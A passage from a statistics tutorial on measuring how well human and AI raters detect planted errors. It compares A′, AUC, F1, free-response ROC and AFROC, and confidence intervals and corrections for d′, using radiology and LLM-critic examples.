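A′ is convenient because it needs no adjustment when a rate is 0 or 1, but it can give odd results in those cases. Suppose a rater flags one document at random from a set of 100, half of which have planted errors. A′ is 0.755 if the flagged document has an error (H = 0.02, F = 0) and 0.245 if it is clean. A rater whose guess is lucky therefore scores about the same as one who catches 35 of 50 errors and flags 18 of 50 clean documents (0.754). With the usual adjustment, d′ is about 0.3 for the lucky guesser and 0.9 for the other rater, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

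Researchers still use A′ and call it nonparametric. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) uses it to score the explanations that recommender systems give for their suggestions. When F exceeds H, the paper's published formula adds the fraction to 0.5 instead of subtracting it, so a system that got every case wrong would receive a perfect score.

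### AUC from confidence ratings

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. A′ estimates this area from one point on the curve, whereas AUC requires several. The easiest way to get them is to ask the rater how confident they are in each verdict, then treat each level of confidence as a possible threshold.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, work through an example from radiology. One reader rated brain scans from 109 patients, 51 of whom had an abnormality, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting only the highest rating as a flag gives one operating point, and including the next rating gives another. The last column is calculated from their counts.

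| Ratings that count as a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 65% | 3% | 2.20 |
| Probably abnormal or higher | 86% | 22% | 1.85 |
| Questionable or higher | 90% | 33% | 1.74 |
| Probably normal or higher | 94% | 43% | 1.74 |

The area under the straight lines joining these points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.893. d′ falls as the threshold loosens, as we would expect if abnormal scans varied more than normal ones, though with so few scans some of the fall may be chance. We could not have seen this fall if the reader had answered only yes or no.

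AUC is also the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. The example has 51 × 58 = 2,958 such pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 of them, the two tied in 310, and the normal scan was higher in 161. Counting half of the ties gives 2,642, which is 0.893 of the total. In a planted-error study, AUC is likewise the probability that the rater finds a randomly chosen flawed document more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This interpretation does not require the evidence curves to have a particular shape or equal widths.

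Raters A and B gave no confidence ratings, so we cannot measure their AUC. If we assume equal-variance normal distributions, we can calculate AUC from d′ as the share of a standard normal curve below d′/√2, which is 0.86 for both raters. An AUC calculated this way is d′ on a different scale and relies on the same assumptions.

With few rating categories, joining the points with straight lines leaves out part of the area under the curve. When Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve based on normal distributions to the same ratings, the area rose to 0.911. This method again assumes that the distributions are normal, but it allows their widths to differ.

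A more serious difficulty for AI raters is that their confidence may carry little information. Chen and colleagues asked their five models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each verdict on a restaurant recommendation. We could combine the verdicts and scores into a single scale from confident acceptance to confident rejection. This might work well for Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose average confidence was 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. A stricter threshold would remove many of its false alarms. The corresponding averages for Qwen3-Next-80B were 94.4 and 94.9. Almost all of its ratings are presumably near the two ends of the scale, so its ROC curve would in effect have one point between the corners, and AUC would add little to the verdicts.

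AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two raters can both have an AUC of 0.86, one with equal variances and the other with a σ of 1.5. If a team can tolerate false alarms on 5% of clean documents, the first rater will catch 46% of errors and the second 58%. If the team can tolerate 50%, the first will catch 94% and the second 90%. A team that knows what false-alarm rate it can tolerate should compare the ROC curves at that rate.

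### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the hit rate:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Rater A has a precision of 30/35, or 86%, and a recall of 60%, so F1 is 0.71. Rater B has a precision of 77% and a recall of 80%, so F1 is 0.78. The formula does not include correct rejections, so with the same hits, misses and false alarms, a rater would get the same F1 for passing 45 sound documents as for passing 45,000.

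F1 ignores correct rejections, so adding easy documents doesn't inflate it. Suppose we add 450 short, obviously sound documents to the test, and rater A passes them all. A's false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% and d′ rises from 1.53 to 2.58, though A is no better at detecting errors, while F1 stays at 0.71. F1 also works for open lists of complaints. The earlier peer reviewer, with three hits, six misses and seven false complaints, has an F1 of 6/19, or 0.32, whether we count correct rejections by sentence or by paragraph.

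The same omission inflates F1 for raters who flag too much. A rater who flags every document without reading scores 0.67 when half the documents have errors, not far below A. When 80% have errors, that rater scores 0.89, more than A (0.74), B (0.86) and even C (0.88). If every document has a planted error, that rater gets a perfect score.

F1 also changes with the threshold. The table below shows rater A's predicted performance at four thresholds, assuming equal-variance normal curves. The last column is based on the same hit and false-alarm rates, but for a collection in which only 5% of documents have errors.

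| Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | d′ | A′ | F1, half flawed | F1, 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 12 | 1.55 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 47 | 25 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The second row is A's actual result and the third matches B's, so B's higher F1 is no evidence that B detects errors better. A′ also changes, though much less. The tiny changes in d′ come from rounding the hits to whole numbers.

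### How the F1 ranking reverses

Half of the documents in the example have errors, which is convenient for an experiment, but the proportion may be very different in practice. Suppose A and B each review 1,000 documents, 50 of which have an error, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Clean documents flagged (of 950) | 95 | 228 |
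| Precision | 24% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Now A is ahead. Neither rater has changed, but there are 19 clean documents for every flawed one, so B's higher false-alarm rate costs much more. If r is the number of clean documents per flawed document, then

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + rF)

The two raters' scores are equal when r = 3.125, which is when about 24% of the documents are flawed. B scores higher than A when the share of flawed documents is larger than that, and lower when it is smaller. C, who has B's hit rate and A's false-alarm rate, scores higher than both at every share.

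An F1 score therefore depends on both the rater and the documents. The same AI critic can get very different F1 scores in two studies because one planted errors in half of its documents and the other in a tenth. Comparing raters on the same documents avoids this problem, but their ranking may still change where errors are more or less frequent.

The dependence on frequency is also the best argument for F1. Someone choosing a reviewer wants to know how many errors it will find and how much time its false alarms will waste, and d′ gives neither. At a frequency of 5%, the user of A's reviews would check 125 flagged documents to find 30 errors, while the user of B's would check 268 to find 40. Finding ten more errors with B would therefore take 143 more checks. An editor might decide that the extra errors aren't worth the extra work, but the equal d′ values would not show this difference. Precision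 and recall do show it, and they apply directly to the user's own documents if the test documents resemble them, including in how often they are wrong.

Even then, F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, because each adds the same amount to the denominator. The more general Fβ treats recall as β times as important as precision. At a frequency of 5%, A still leads on F2, by 0.46 to 0.43, but B leads on F3, by 0.56 to 0.52. Readers need the precision and recall, not just the F1 score, to choose their own weighting.

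Researchers do not have to build a test in which 95% of the documents are clean. They can measure H and F on a balanced set, where each rate rests on a decent number of cases, and then calculate the precision at any frequency p:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

This assumes that raters keep the same threshold when errors become rare, which people may not do.

### Choosing an index

The choice depends mainly on what the rater produces.

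| Rater's output | Suitable index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per document, with clean controls | d′ | Assumes normal curves of equal width |
| Verdicts with confidence ratings, with clean controls | AUC | Needs ratings that reflect the evidence |
| Open list of complaints | Precision and recall, with F1 as a summary | Changes with the threshold and error frequency |

When raters give only verdicts, d′ is most trustworthy for comparing raters with similar criteria. When their criteria are far apart, as A's and B's are, recalculating d_a for a few values of σ shows whether the conclusion depends on assuming equal widths. A′ doesn't solve this problem, because it also assumes a particular family of curves, and a less plausible one. Publishing H and F for each rater lets others repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

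Confidence ratings take little effort to collect and let researchers test the equal-variance assumption rather than rely on it. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* reports that they also give a more dependable measure of sensitivity. It compared several methods for analysing such ratings and found area measures the most consistent. Where ratings are impractical, Miyoshi and colleagues suggest using response times, treating faster verdicts as more confident. In their datasets, this gave an average d_a within about 5% of the one from confidence ratings. The method may work poorly for long documents, since review time also depends on a paper's length and difficulty.

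Another option is to have the rater choose between the two versions of a document, as in the *Tampered ML* study. Macmillan and Creelman explain that if the rater isn't biased toward either position, the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve, without any assumption about distributions.

For open lists, researchers should judge whether unmatched complaints identify real errors before calculating precision or F1, and report how often errors occurred in the test material. They can also use a free-response curve, which plots the hit rate against the number of false complaints per document and shows how both change with the threshold.

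## Free-response ROC: scoring many located complaints per document

A radiologist may mark one suspicious spot on a mammogram, several or none, just as a peer reviewer may raise any number of complaints. Ordinary ROC analysis uses one rating for the whole image and ignores where the reader thinks the disease is. Chakraborty (2013), in *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis*, explains how this can credit a reader who is right for the wrong reason. If a reader overlooks a tumour and marks normal tissue in the same image, the analysis records a hit because the patient has cancer and the reader called the image abnormal. A peer reviewer who misses the planted error in a paper and rejects the paper over an invented one gets the same undeserved credit.

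Scoring each mark separately removes the undeserved hit but brings back the problem of finding a denominator for false marks. Free-response methods divide the number of false marks by the number of images, so the result has no upper limit. An alternative is to divide the area of the image by the area of a typical lesion (a piece of diseased tissue) and use the result as the number of opportunities for a false mark. Chakraborty's online chapter *Empirical plots from FROC data* rejects this because lesions differ in size, some regions are more likely than others to contain them, and radiologists do not give every region equal attention. The same objections apply to counting the sentences or paragraphs of a paper as opportunities.

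### From faint tones to X-rays

The method comes from research on hearing. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, another of Chakraborty's chapters, traces the term "free response" to a 1961 experiment by Egan and colleagues. A light showed listeners when to pay attention. While it was on, any number of brief tones might occur, and the listeners pressed a button each time they thought they heard one. In 1969 Miller introduced the free-response ROC curve, or FROC curve, to plot the results of such tasks.

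Bunch and colleagues recognised in 1977 that radiology had the same problem, and ran the first free-response experiment with images. In 1986 Chakraborty and colleagues used the method to test whether a new digital chest X-ray device was as good as a conventional one. Their images showed a model of a human chest with simulated lesions, so this was in effect a planted-error study. Readers marked the lesions with a grease pencil on a transparent overlay. Chakraborty introduced the alternative FROC curve (AFROC) in 1989, following an idea in the paper by Bunch and colleagues. Chakraborty and Berbaum added weights for individual lesions in 2004.

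Radiologists still use these methods. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, had 35 readers mark and rate every suspected lesion in 30 mammogram cases, and reported an AFROC score alongside the ordinary AUC. But they compared their AI model with the readers only by case, using the single cancer probability the model gave each case.

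Localization ROC (LROC) is a stricter format in which the reader rates how likely the image is to contain a lesion, then marks the single most suspicious place, even if the image looks normal. A detection counts only if the mark is acceptably close to the lesion. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, gave volunteers this kind of task with artificial images, half of which contained a single lesion.

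To use LROC with documents, a researcher could ask raters how sure they are that a paper contains a serious error and have them quote the passage most likely to contain it. This suits studies with one planted error per document, and raters can't gain by listing more complaints. But a rater who notices the planted error and considers an unplanted flaw more serious will quote that flaw instead and score a miss. LROC also discards most of what a rater finds when a document has several planted errors.

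### Translating marks into complaints

Each part of a free-response study has a counterpart in a study of critiques.

| Radiology | Planted-error study |
|---|---|
| Image or case | Document |
| Lesion | Planted error |
| Mark | Complaint |
| Location of the mark | Passage that the complaint quotes or names |
| Rating | Confidence in the complaint |
| Weight of the lesion | Severity of the planted error |
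| Lesion localization | Complaint that matches a planted error |
| Non-lesion localization | False complaint |

Radiologists who insert lesions into healthy scans can count every other mark as false, but when a complaint about a document matches no known error, someone must first judge whether it identifies a real one.

A mark counts as a lesion localization if it falls within a set distance of a lesion, called the acceptance radius. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests imagining two touching coins, each the size of the lesion. For a round lesion 10 mm across, the coins' centres are 10 mm apart, so any mark within 10 mm of the lesion's centre is a match. The chapter advises against applying such rules rigidly and recommends asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. Chakraborty adds that the criterion should be similar for all the systems compared, because a more lenient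 one would favour the system it applied to.

For documents, a list of acceptable passages for each planted error works better than a radius measured in lines, like the five-line margin in Song's point system. Closeness means less in text than in an image, because two passages that contradict each other may be pages apart, while neighbouring sentences may concern different things. The reason given in a complaint must also match the planted error, since reviewers can make quite different complaints about the same sentence, whereas a radiologist's mark always means that there is a lesion at that spot.

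Raters may also report the same thing twice. Radiologists rarely do this, but detection software often marks several points in one area. Its designers usually merge these into one mark and keep the highest rating. The same rule works for a critic that raises a problem in its summary and again in its detailed comments.

### The FROC and AFROC curves

The analyst picks a confidence level t, ignores all complaints rated lower, and calculates three quantities:

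lesion localization fraction, LLF = planted errors found / all planted errors

non-lesion localization fraction, NLF = false complaints / all documents

false-positive fraction, FPF = clean documents with at least one false complaint / all clean documents

LLF is the hit rate per planted error, and FPF is the false-alarm rate per document. Lowering the threshold t admits more complaints and gives new values of LLF, NLF and FPF. The FROC curve plots LLF against NLF, and the AFROC curve plots LLF against FPF.

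The area under a FROC curve is a poor score because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. A rater can increase the area by making more false complaints, which extend the curve to the right. A perfect rater, who finds every error and makes no false complaints, has a curve that goes straight up and has no area under it.

*Empirical plots from FROC data* shows the effect in a study with four readers and five imaging methods. One reader had an ordinary AUC of 0.90 with the first method but a FROC area of 0.24. Another reader, using the second method, had a lower AUC (0.82) but twice the FROC area (0.48). Across all 20 combinations of reader and method, FROC area was almost unrelated to AUC (R² = 0.03), and the slight relation was negative. AFROC area followed AUC much more closely (R² = 0.73).

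The AFROC curve avoids the problem because FPF cannot exceed 1. Analysts extend the curve in a straight line from the last observed point to the top right corner. The area under the whole curve is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error has a higher rating than every false complaint about a randomly chosen clean document, with ties counting as half.

AFROC gives every planted error the same influence, so a document with three errors counts three times as much as a document with one. The weighted AFROC (wAFROC) corrects this. Each error gets a weight, and the weights within a document add up to 1. The vertical axis becomes

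wLLF = total weight of the planted errors found / number of flawed documents

and the horizontal axis stays the same. If each document has only one planted error, all the weights are 1 and the two curves are identical.

### A worked example

A critic reviews seven documents and rates its confidence in each complaint from 0 to 100.

| Document | Planted errors | False complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, found (90) | None |
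| 2 | One, missed | None |
| 3 | Two, one found (70) and one missed | None |
| 4 (clean) | – | One (80) |
| 5 (clean) | – | One (40) |
| 6 (clean) | – | None |
| 7 (clean) | – | None |

At a threshold of 50, the critic finds two of the four planted errors, so LLF is 50%. The only remaining false complaint is the one rated 80, so NLF is 1/7 (about 0.14 false complaints per document) and FPF is 1/4. Lowering the threshold step by step gives all the points on the curves.

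| Lowest rating counted | LLF | wLLF | NLF | FPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25% | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 25% | 33% | 0.14 | 25% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 0.14 | 25% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.29 | 50% |

We can calculate the weighted area without plotting, using the rule in *Meanings of FROC figures of merit*. We compare the rating of every planted error with that of the highest-rated false complaint about every clean document. The error scores 1 if its rating is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. A missed error and a clean document without complaints both have the lowest possible rating, so they tie. The errors in documents 1 and 2 have a weight of 1, and the two in document 3 have a weight of ½ each.

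| Planted error | Against 80 | Against 40 | Against none | Against none | Sum | Weight | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1, rated 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Document 2, missed | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document 3, rated 70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ½ | 1.5 |
| Document 3, missed | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0.5 |

The weighted sums total 7. Three flawed documents and four clean ones make 12 pairs, so the weighted area is 7/12, or 0.58. The plain sums total 9 across 16 comparisons, so the unweighted AFROC area is 9/16, or 0.56.

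Measuring the area under the weighted curve gives the same answer. The curve has a height of 1/3 as FPF goes from 0 to 25%, which contributes 0.083, and a height of 1/2 from 25% to 50%, which contributes 0.125. The area under the straight line from there to the corner adds 0.375, nearly two thirds of the total. This last part is large because the critic correctly left two clean documents alone.

Analysts can give a missed error the lowest rating because they know it was there. They cannot do the same for suspicions the critic considered and left out, since nobody knows how many there were, so the FROC curve has to stop at its last observed point, here 0.29 false complaints per document.

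### Weights and severity

Weights can also represent severity. If the error that the critic found in document 3 is much more serious than the one it missed, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the area rises to 0.65. With the weights reversed, it falls to 0.52. Medical researchers can base weights on how deadly each type of lesion is, but there are no comparable statistics for errors in documents, so the weights would be a matter of judgement. Even for medical images, Chakraborty's chapter *Analyzing FROC data* recommends equal weights unless there are strong clinical reasons not to use them.

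The weights measure an error's severity only relative to other errors in the same document. A document whose one planted error is a misspelling has a total weight of 1, the same as a document whose one error invalidates its conclusion. Severity weights therefore have no effect in a study with one planted error per document.

An alternative is to score each level of severity separately. Thorén, Johnsson and colleagues (2021), in *Extracolonic Findings*, did this with abdominal scans of 49 patients at standard and very low radiation doses. Five radiologists marked anything abnormal outside the colon and graded its importance. When every abnormality counted, detection was better at the standard dose, with an AFROC area of 0.67 against 0.62. When the analysis included only findings that might need follow-up, and the radiologist had to grade them as such, the areas were 0.50 and 0.48, a difference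 that chance could easily explain.

In the second analysis, Thorén and colleagues counted a mark as false if the radiologist had graded an unimportant finding as important. This happened 199 times over the two doses, while radiologists reported an important abnormality where the reference standard had none only 39 times. Applied to critiques, the same rule would count a nitpick as false if the critic presented it as a serious error. Critics would be penalised for exaggerating small problems, but not for mentioning them and calling them small.

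### What an area of 0.5 means

A critic that never complains has an area of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. *Empirical plots from FROC data* defends this with the example of an expert radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in any healthy patient and whose other patients have lesions too faint for anyone to find. Clearing the healthy patients takes skill, so the expert deserves some credit. The defence is weaker for an AI critic, because a program that returns an empty list for every document also scores 0.5 without reading anything. The critic in the worked example found half of the errors and scored only 0.08 higher.

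An ordinary AUC of 0.5 means guessing, but a rater who places marks at random has an AFROC area near 0, because random marks rarely land on an error and put a false complaint in every clean document. Unlike d′, the AFROC area therefore still makes sense when a hit requires a match but any false complaint about a clean document counts against the rater.

A study of chest X-rays shows how much the area under the curve can differ from a count of hits. For *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* (2021), Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues inserted 370 artificial nodules into healthy lung scans and turned the scans into 201 X-ray images. Nine radiologists had 20 seconds per image to mark nodules and rate their confidence from 1 to 100, and two neural networks examined the same images. A mark counted as a hit if it was less than 30 pixels from a nodule.

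| Reader | Nodules found (of 370) | False marks | Weighted AFROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 6 | 294 | 35 | 0.87 |
| RetinaNet (network) | 268 | 66 | 0.81 |
| Radiologist 4 | 185 | 9 | 0.74 |
| U-Net (network) | 256 | 279 | 0.58 |
| Radiologist 8 | 281 | 276 | 0.54 |

Radiologist 8 found 96 more nodules than radiologist 4 but had a much smaller area, barely above the score for marking nothing. The two networks, U-Net and RetinaNet, found similar numbers of nodules, but U-Net made four times as many false marks. Radiologist 8 would have ranked ahead of both networks on catch rate alone.

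Only 20 of the 201 images had no nodules, and the weighted area excludes false marks on the other 181. The scores therefore depend heavily on how each reader handled those 20 images. A planted-error study with few clean documents would have the same weakness.

### Critics that give no confidence

Many critics simply list their complaints. Without ratings, every complaint is equal, and the AFROC curve has one point between its corners. Let L be the value of wLLF at that point and F the value of FPF. A found error scores 1 against a clean document without complaints and ½ against one with a false complaint. A missed error scores ½ and 0. Then

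area = L(1 − F) + ½LF + ½(1 − L)(1 − F) = (1 + L − F)/2

In the worked example, L and F are both 0.5, so the area without ratings is 0.50, the same as for a critic that makes no complaints. With ratings it rises to 0.58, because the critic was surer of one real error than of either false complaint. Without ratings, the area adds no information beyond L and F, so it is simpler to publish those two rates.

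Researchers can ask the critic to rate its confidence in each complaint, though some models give nearly the same rating whether they are right or wrong, as Qwen3-Next-80B did in the restaurant study. The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities, but a given rating has to mean the same thing in every document. Suppose a critic always rates its main complaint 95 and its second complaint 60. If every planted error is a second complaint and the main complaint about every clean document is false, the critic has found every error but has an area of 0.

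A second model could rate the complaints instead. U-Net outlines suspected nodules without scoring them, so Schultheiss and colleagues trained another network to score each outline. The resulting area measures the two models together, so U-Net's 0.58 may reflect poor scoring as well as its many false detections. One could also run the critic ten times on each document and rate each complaint by the share of runs that raise it, but this requires matching complaints across runs.

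### Errors with no location, or with several

Some errors are omissions, such as a missing control group or an undisclosed conflict of interest, so a reviewer has no passage to quote. If omissions are especially hard to notice, as Litvak's results suggest, a study that leaves them out would overstate how well critics find errors.

Radiologists have a similar difficulty with diseases that spread throughout an organ. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* recommends ordinary ROC analysis for diffuse lung disease, where location is irrelevant or obvious. The equivalent for omissions would be a separate rating for the whole document, such as how sure the rater is that it leaves out something essential. However, a rater could give a high rating because of the wrong omission, and would again get credit for being right for the wrong reason.

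Omissions can also stay in the free-response analysis. The area calculation uses only the ratings of each planted error and of the highest-rated false complaint about each clean document. Location matters only when a judge decides whether a complaint matches an error, and for an omission the judge can decide on content alone. "The paper never says how patients were assigned to treatments" identifies a deleted sentence about randomisation without quoting anything. Without a location to check, vague complaints such as "the methods lack detail" are more likely to pass as matches, so omissions need a stricter test of content and a separate measurement of how often complaints match them by chance.

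Other errors appear in several places. An experimenter who changes a sample size may have to change it in the abstract, the methods and a table to keep the paper consistent. If the error in document 1 were of this kind and the analyst counted it as three errors, all rated 90, LLF at a threshold of 50 would rise from 50% to 67%, and the unweighted area would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. The weighted area would stay at 0.58, because the three parts would share a total weight of 1.

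Even the weighted area falls, to 0.42, if the critic mentions only one of the three passages, because the other two count as misses. Yet the critic identified the error, and an author could easily correct the other passages. It is better to record one error with three acceptable locations and give it the highest rating of any matching complaint. Further complaints about the same error then count as duplicates rather than false alarms.

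### False complaints that the area leaves out

The AFROC area counts only the highest-rated false complaint about each clean document. If the critic in the worked example made ten more false complaints about document 4, all rated below 80, the area would still be 0.58. But someone would have to read those extra complaints, which would raise the average number of false complaints per document at the lowest threshold from 0.29 to 1.7.

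This matters less in breast screening, where marks are rare. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* cites a University of Pittsburgh estimate that about 90% of screening cases received no marks and most of the others received one. AI critics can make far more complaints per document, as GPT-5.5 did with the one-sentence prompt in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. If a critic makes at least one false complaint about every clean document, FPF reaches 100% at the lowest threshold, and the area depends entirely on whether the critic rates its false complaints lower than the real errors.

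False complaints about flawed documents do not affect the AFROC area. The AFROC1 variant counts them by comparing each planted error with the highest-rated false complaint about each document, flawed or clean. Thorén and colleagues used AFROC1 for their first analysis because they had very few normal cases. In the worked example, the weighted AFROC1 area is 0.65. If the critic also made a false complaint rated 95 about document 2, the weighted AFROC1 area would fall to 0.55, but the ordinary weighted AFROC area would not change. Researchers who plant errors in nearly all of their documents may have to use AFROC1.

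As with ordinary ROC curves, a team that knows how many false complaints it can tolerate may learn more from the point on the FROC curve at that number than from any area measure. If a critic's curve stops before that point, the team would have to ask the critic to also report complaints it is less certain about.

Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, fit smooth curves to estimate such points, and say their method also applies outside radiology. The method assumes that a detection in one place does not affect detections elsewhere, which they consider reasonable for software that analyses images. The assumption is more doubtful for a language model, which writes its complaints one after another, so earlier ones can affect later ones.

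## Estimating sensitivity from few errors, raters and documents

Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of them. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, takes this as a sign that models can detect errors about as well as human experts. The detection rate was 54%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 29% to 77%, which is too wide to show that the models match human experts.

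Planted errors take effort to write, so studies tend to have few of them, and often few raters. Large numbers of judgments usually come from judging the same material repeatedly. Chen and colleagues, for example, analysed 4,551 verdicts on only 19 tasks. Estimates of d′ are noisier than hit rates because they also depend on the false-alarm rate.

### A confidence interval for d′

Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, examines the usual approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967. With n₁ flawed documents and n₀ clean ones,

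variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. The curve is low far from its centre, so the same uncertainty in a rate produces more uncertainty in d′ when the rate is close to 0 or 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d′.

Rater A has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.10, from 50 documents of each kind. The height of the normal curve is 0.386 for H and 0.175 for F, so the hits contribute 0.032 to the variance of d′ and the false alarms contribute 0.058. The standard error is therefore 0.30, and the 95% interval around A's d′ of 1.53 runs from 0.94 to 2.12.

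Rater C, with the same F and an H of 0.80, has a d′ of 2.12 and an interval from 1.51 to 2.74. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.59 between C and A has a standard error of 0.44 and an interval from −0.27 to 1.44. C may well be better than A, but this study isn't enough to establish it. A test of the hit rates alone would give a significant difference (p = 0.03) because it leaves out the uncertainty about false alarms.

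A study has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With 50 documents of each kind per rater, that is a difference in d′ of about 1.35. To differ from A by that much, a rater with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch about 95% of errors, compared with A's 60%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.59 would require about 215 documents of each kind.

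Nearly two thirds of A's variance comes from the clean documents, where A raised only five false alarms. Adding 50 clean documents would therefore reduce the standard error to 0.25, compared with 0.27 for 50 flawed ones.

Miller checked the approximation by calculating the exact distribution of d′ for raters with no bias towards flagging or passing. The approximation is quite accurate when d′ is at most 2.5 and there are more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind. For an observed d′ of 1.5 from 64 trials of each kind, the exact upper limit is 1.955 and the approximate one is 1.981. Both calculations assume that trials are independent and that the rater behaves consistently. *Variation of d′ estimates in two versions of the A-Not A task*, which used many judgments from a small group of people, reports more variation than the theory predicts, so the interval for A is probably too narrow.

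### Perfect scores

If a rater catches every planted error, H is 1 and d′ is infinite, because no finite point on a bell curve has the whole curve to its left. A false-alarm rate of 0 causes the same problem. Such rates often reflect luck and a small sample. A rater who catches 97% of errors in the long run has about a 22% chance of catching all 50 errors in a test.

Analysts commonly use one of two repairs. The log-linear correction adds half a case to every cell of the four-outcome table:

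H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed documents + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (clean documents + 1)

This correction applies to every rater, whether or not a rate is extreme, and lowers A's d′ from 1.53 to 1.49. The 1/(2n) rule, which Zhou and Liao used, changes only rates of 0 and 1. It replaces 0 with 1/(2n) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of documents used to calculate that rate.

Under either rule, the d′ of a rater who catches every error depends heavily on the size of the test. The table gives d′ for such a rater who also flags 10% of clean documents.

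| Documents of each kind | d′, log-linear | d′, 1/(2n) rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 3.24 |
| 50 | 3.57 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 3.84 | 3.86 |
| 500 | 4.37 | 4.37 |

The observed rates are the same in every row, so comparing a rater tested on 20 documents with one tested on 100 can show a difference where none exists. The bias can also favour the smaller test. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which every participant had a true d′ of 2.56. Half the participants had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

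Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulation. The log-linear correction usually had less bias and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2n) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. Both did badly for people who say yes to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2n) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. Estimates for an AI critic that flags almost every document would be distorted in the same way. A later paper, *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task*, compared corrections by mean squared error and favored two others, a 1/N rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear one.

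A study with hit rates at the ceiling, like the one on restaurants, needs errors that are harder to detect more than it needs a better formula, because no correction can recover information that the test didn't collect.

### Pooled rates and averaged values

A single d′ calculated from all raters' combined hits and false alarms is misleading if the raters have different thresholds, for example if one is very cautious and another flags readily. Researchers may be tempted to combine the counts this way when each rater judges only a few documents.

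| | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 25 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| K | 49 | 25 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Pooled | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 1.29 | 0 |

Raters J and K are equally sensitive, and their d′ values average 2.05, but their pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.29. Both raters' operating points lie on the same ROC curve, which bulges towards the top left. The pooled point is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so it falls below the curve. Raters A and B have closer thresholds, so pooling lowers d′ less, from an average of 1.54 to 1.48.

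A change in how much raters' thresholds differ can therefore look like a change in sensitivity. If an AI critique led J and K to adopt similar thresholds, their pooled d′ would rise even if neither became better at seeing errors.

Averaging individual d′ values also has a weakness when each rater makes few judgments. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people made an average of two judgments each about whether their teammates in an online task were human or AI. The pooled d′ was 0.117, while the average of the individual values was −0.012. For someone with one AI and one human teammate, the log-linear correction allows only three values (−1.35, 0 and 1.35), and the 1/(2n) rule gives 0 whatever the person answers. People in all-human groups had no AI teammate to identify, so they had no hit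 rate. Both estimates are close to zero, so either one supports the finding that people could not tell the difference.

In simulations reported in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (Hautus, 1997), pooling people's responses was less biased when each person had few trials, and averaging their individual estimates was less biased when each had many. The crossover depends on the true d′, on how biased people are and on how much their thresholds vary, so there is no universal cut-off. Pooling over documents is also a problem, because some are harder than others. *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey et al., 2008) shows that averaging over either items or participants distorts the results, and recommends modelling both kinds of variation.

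### Many judgments on the same documents

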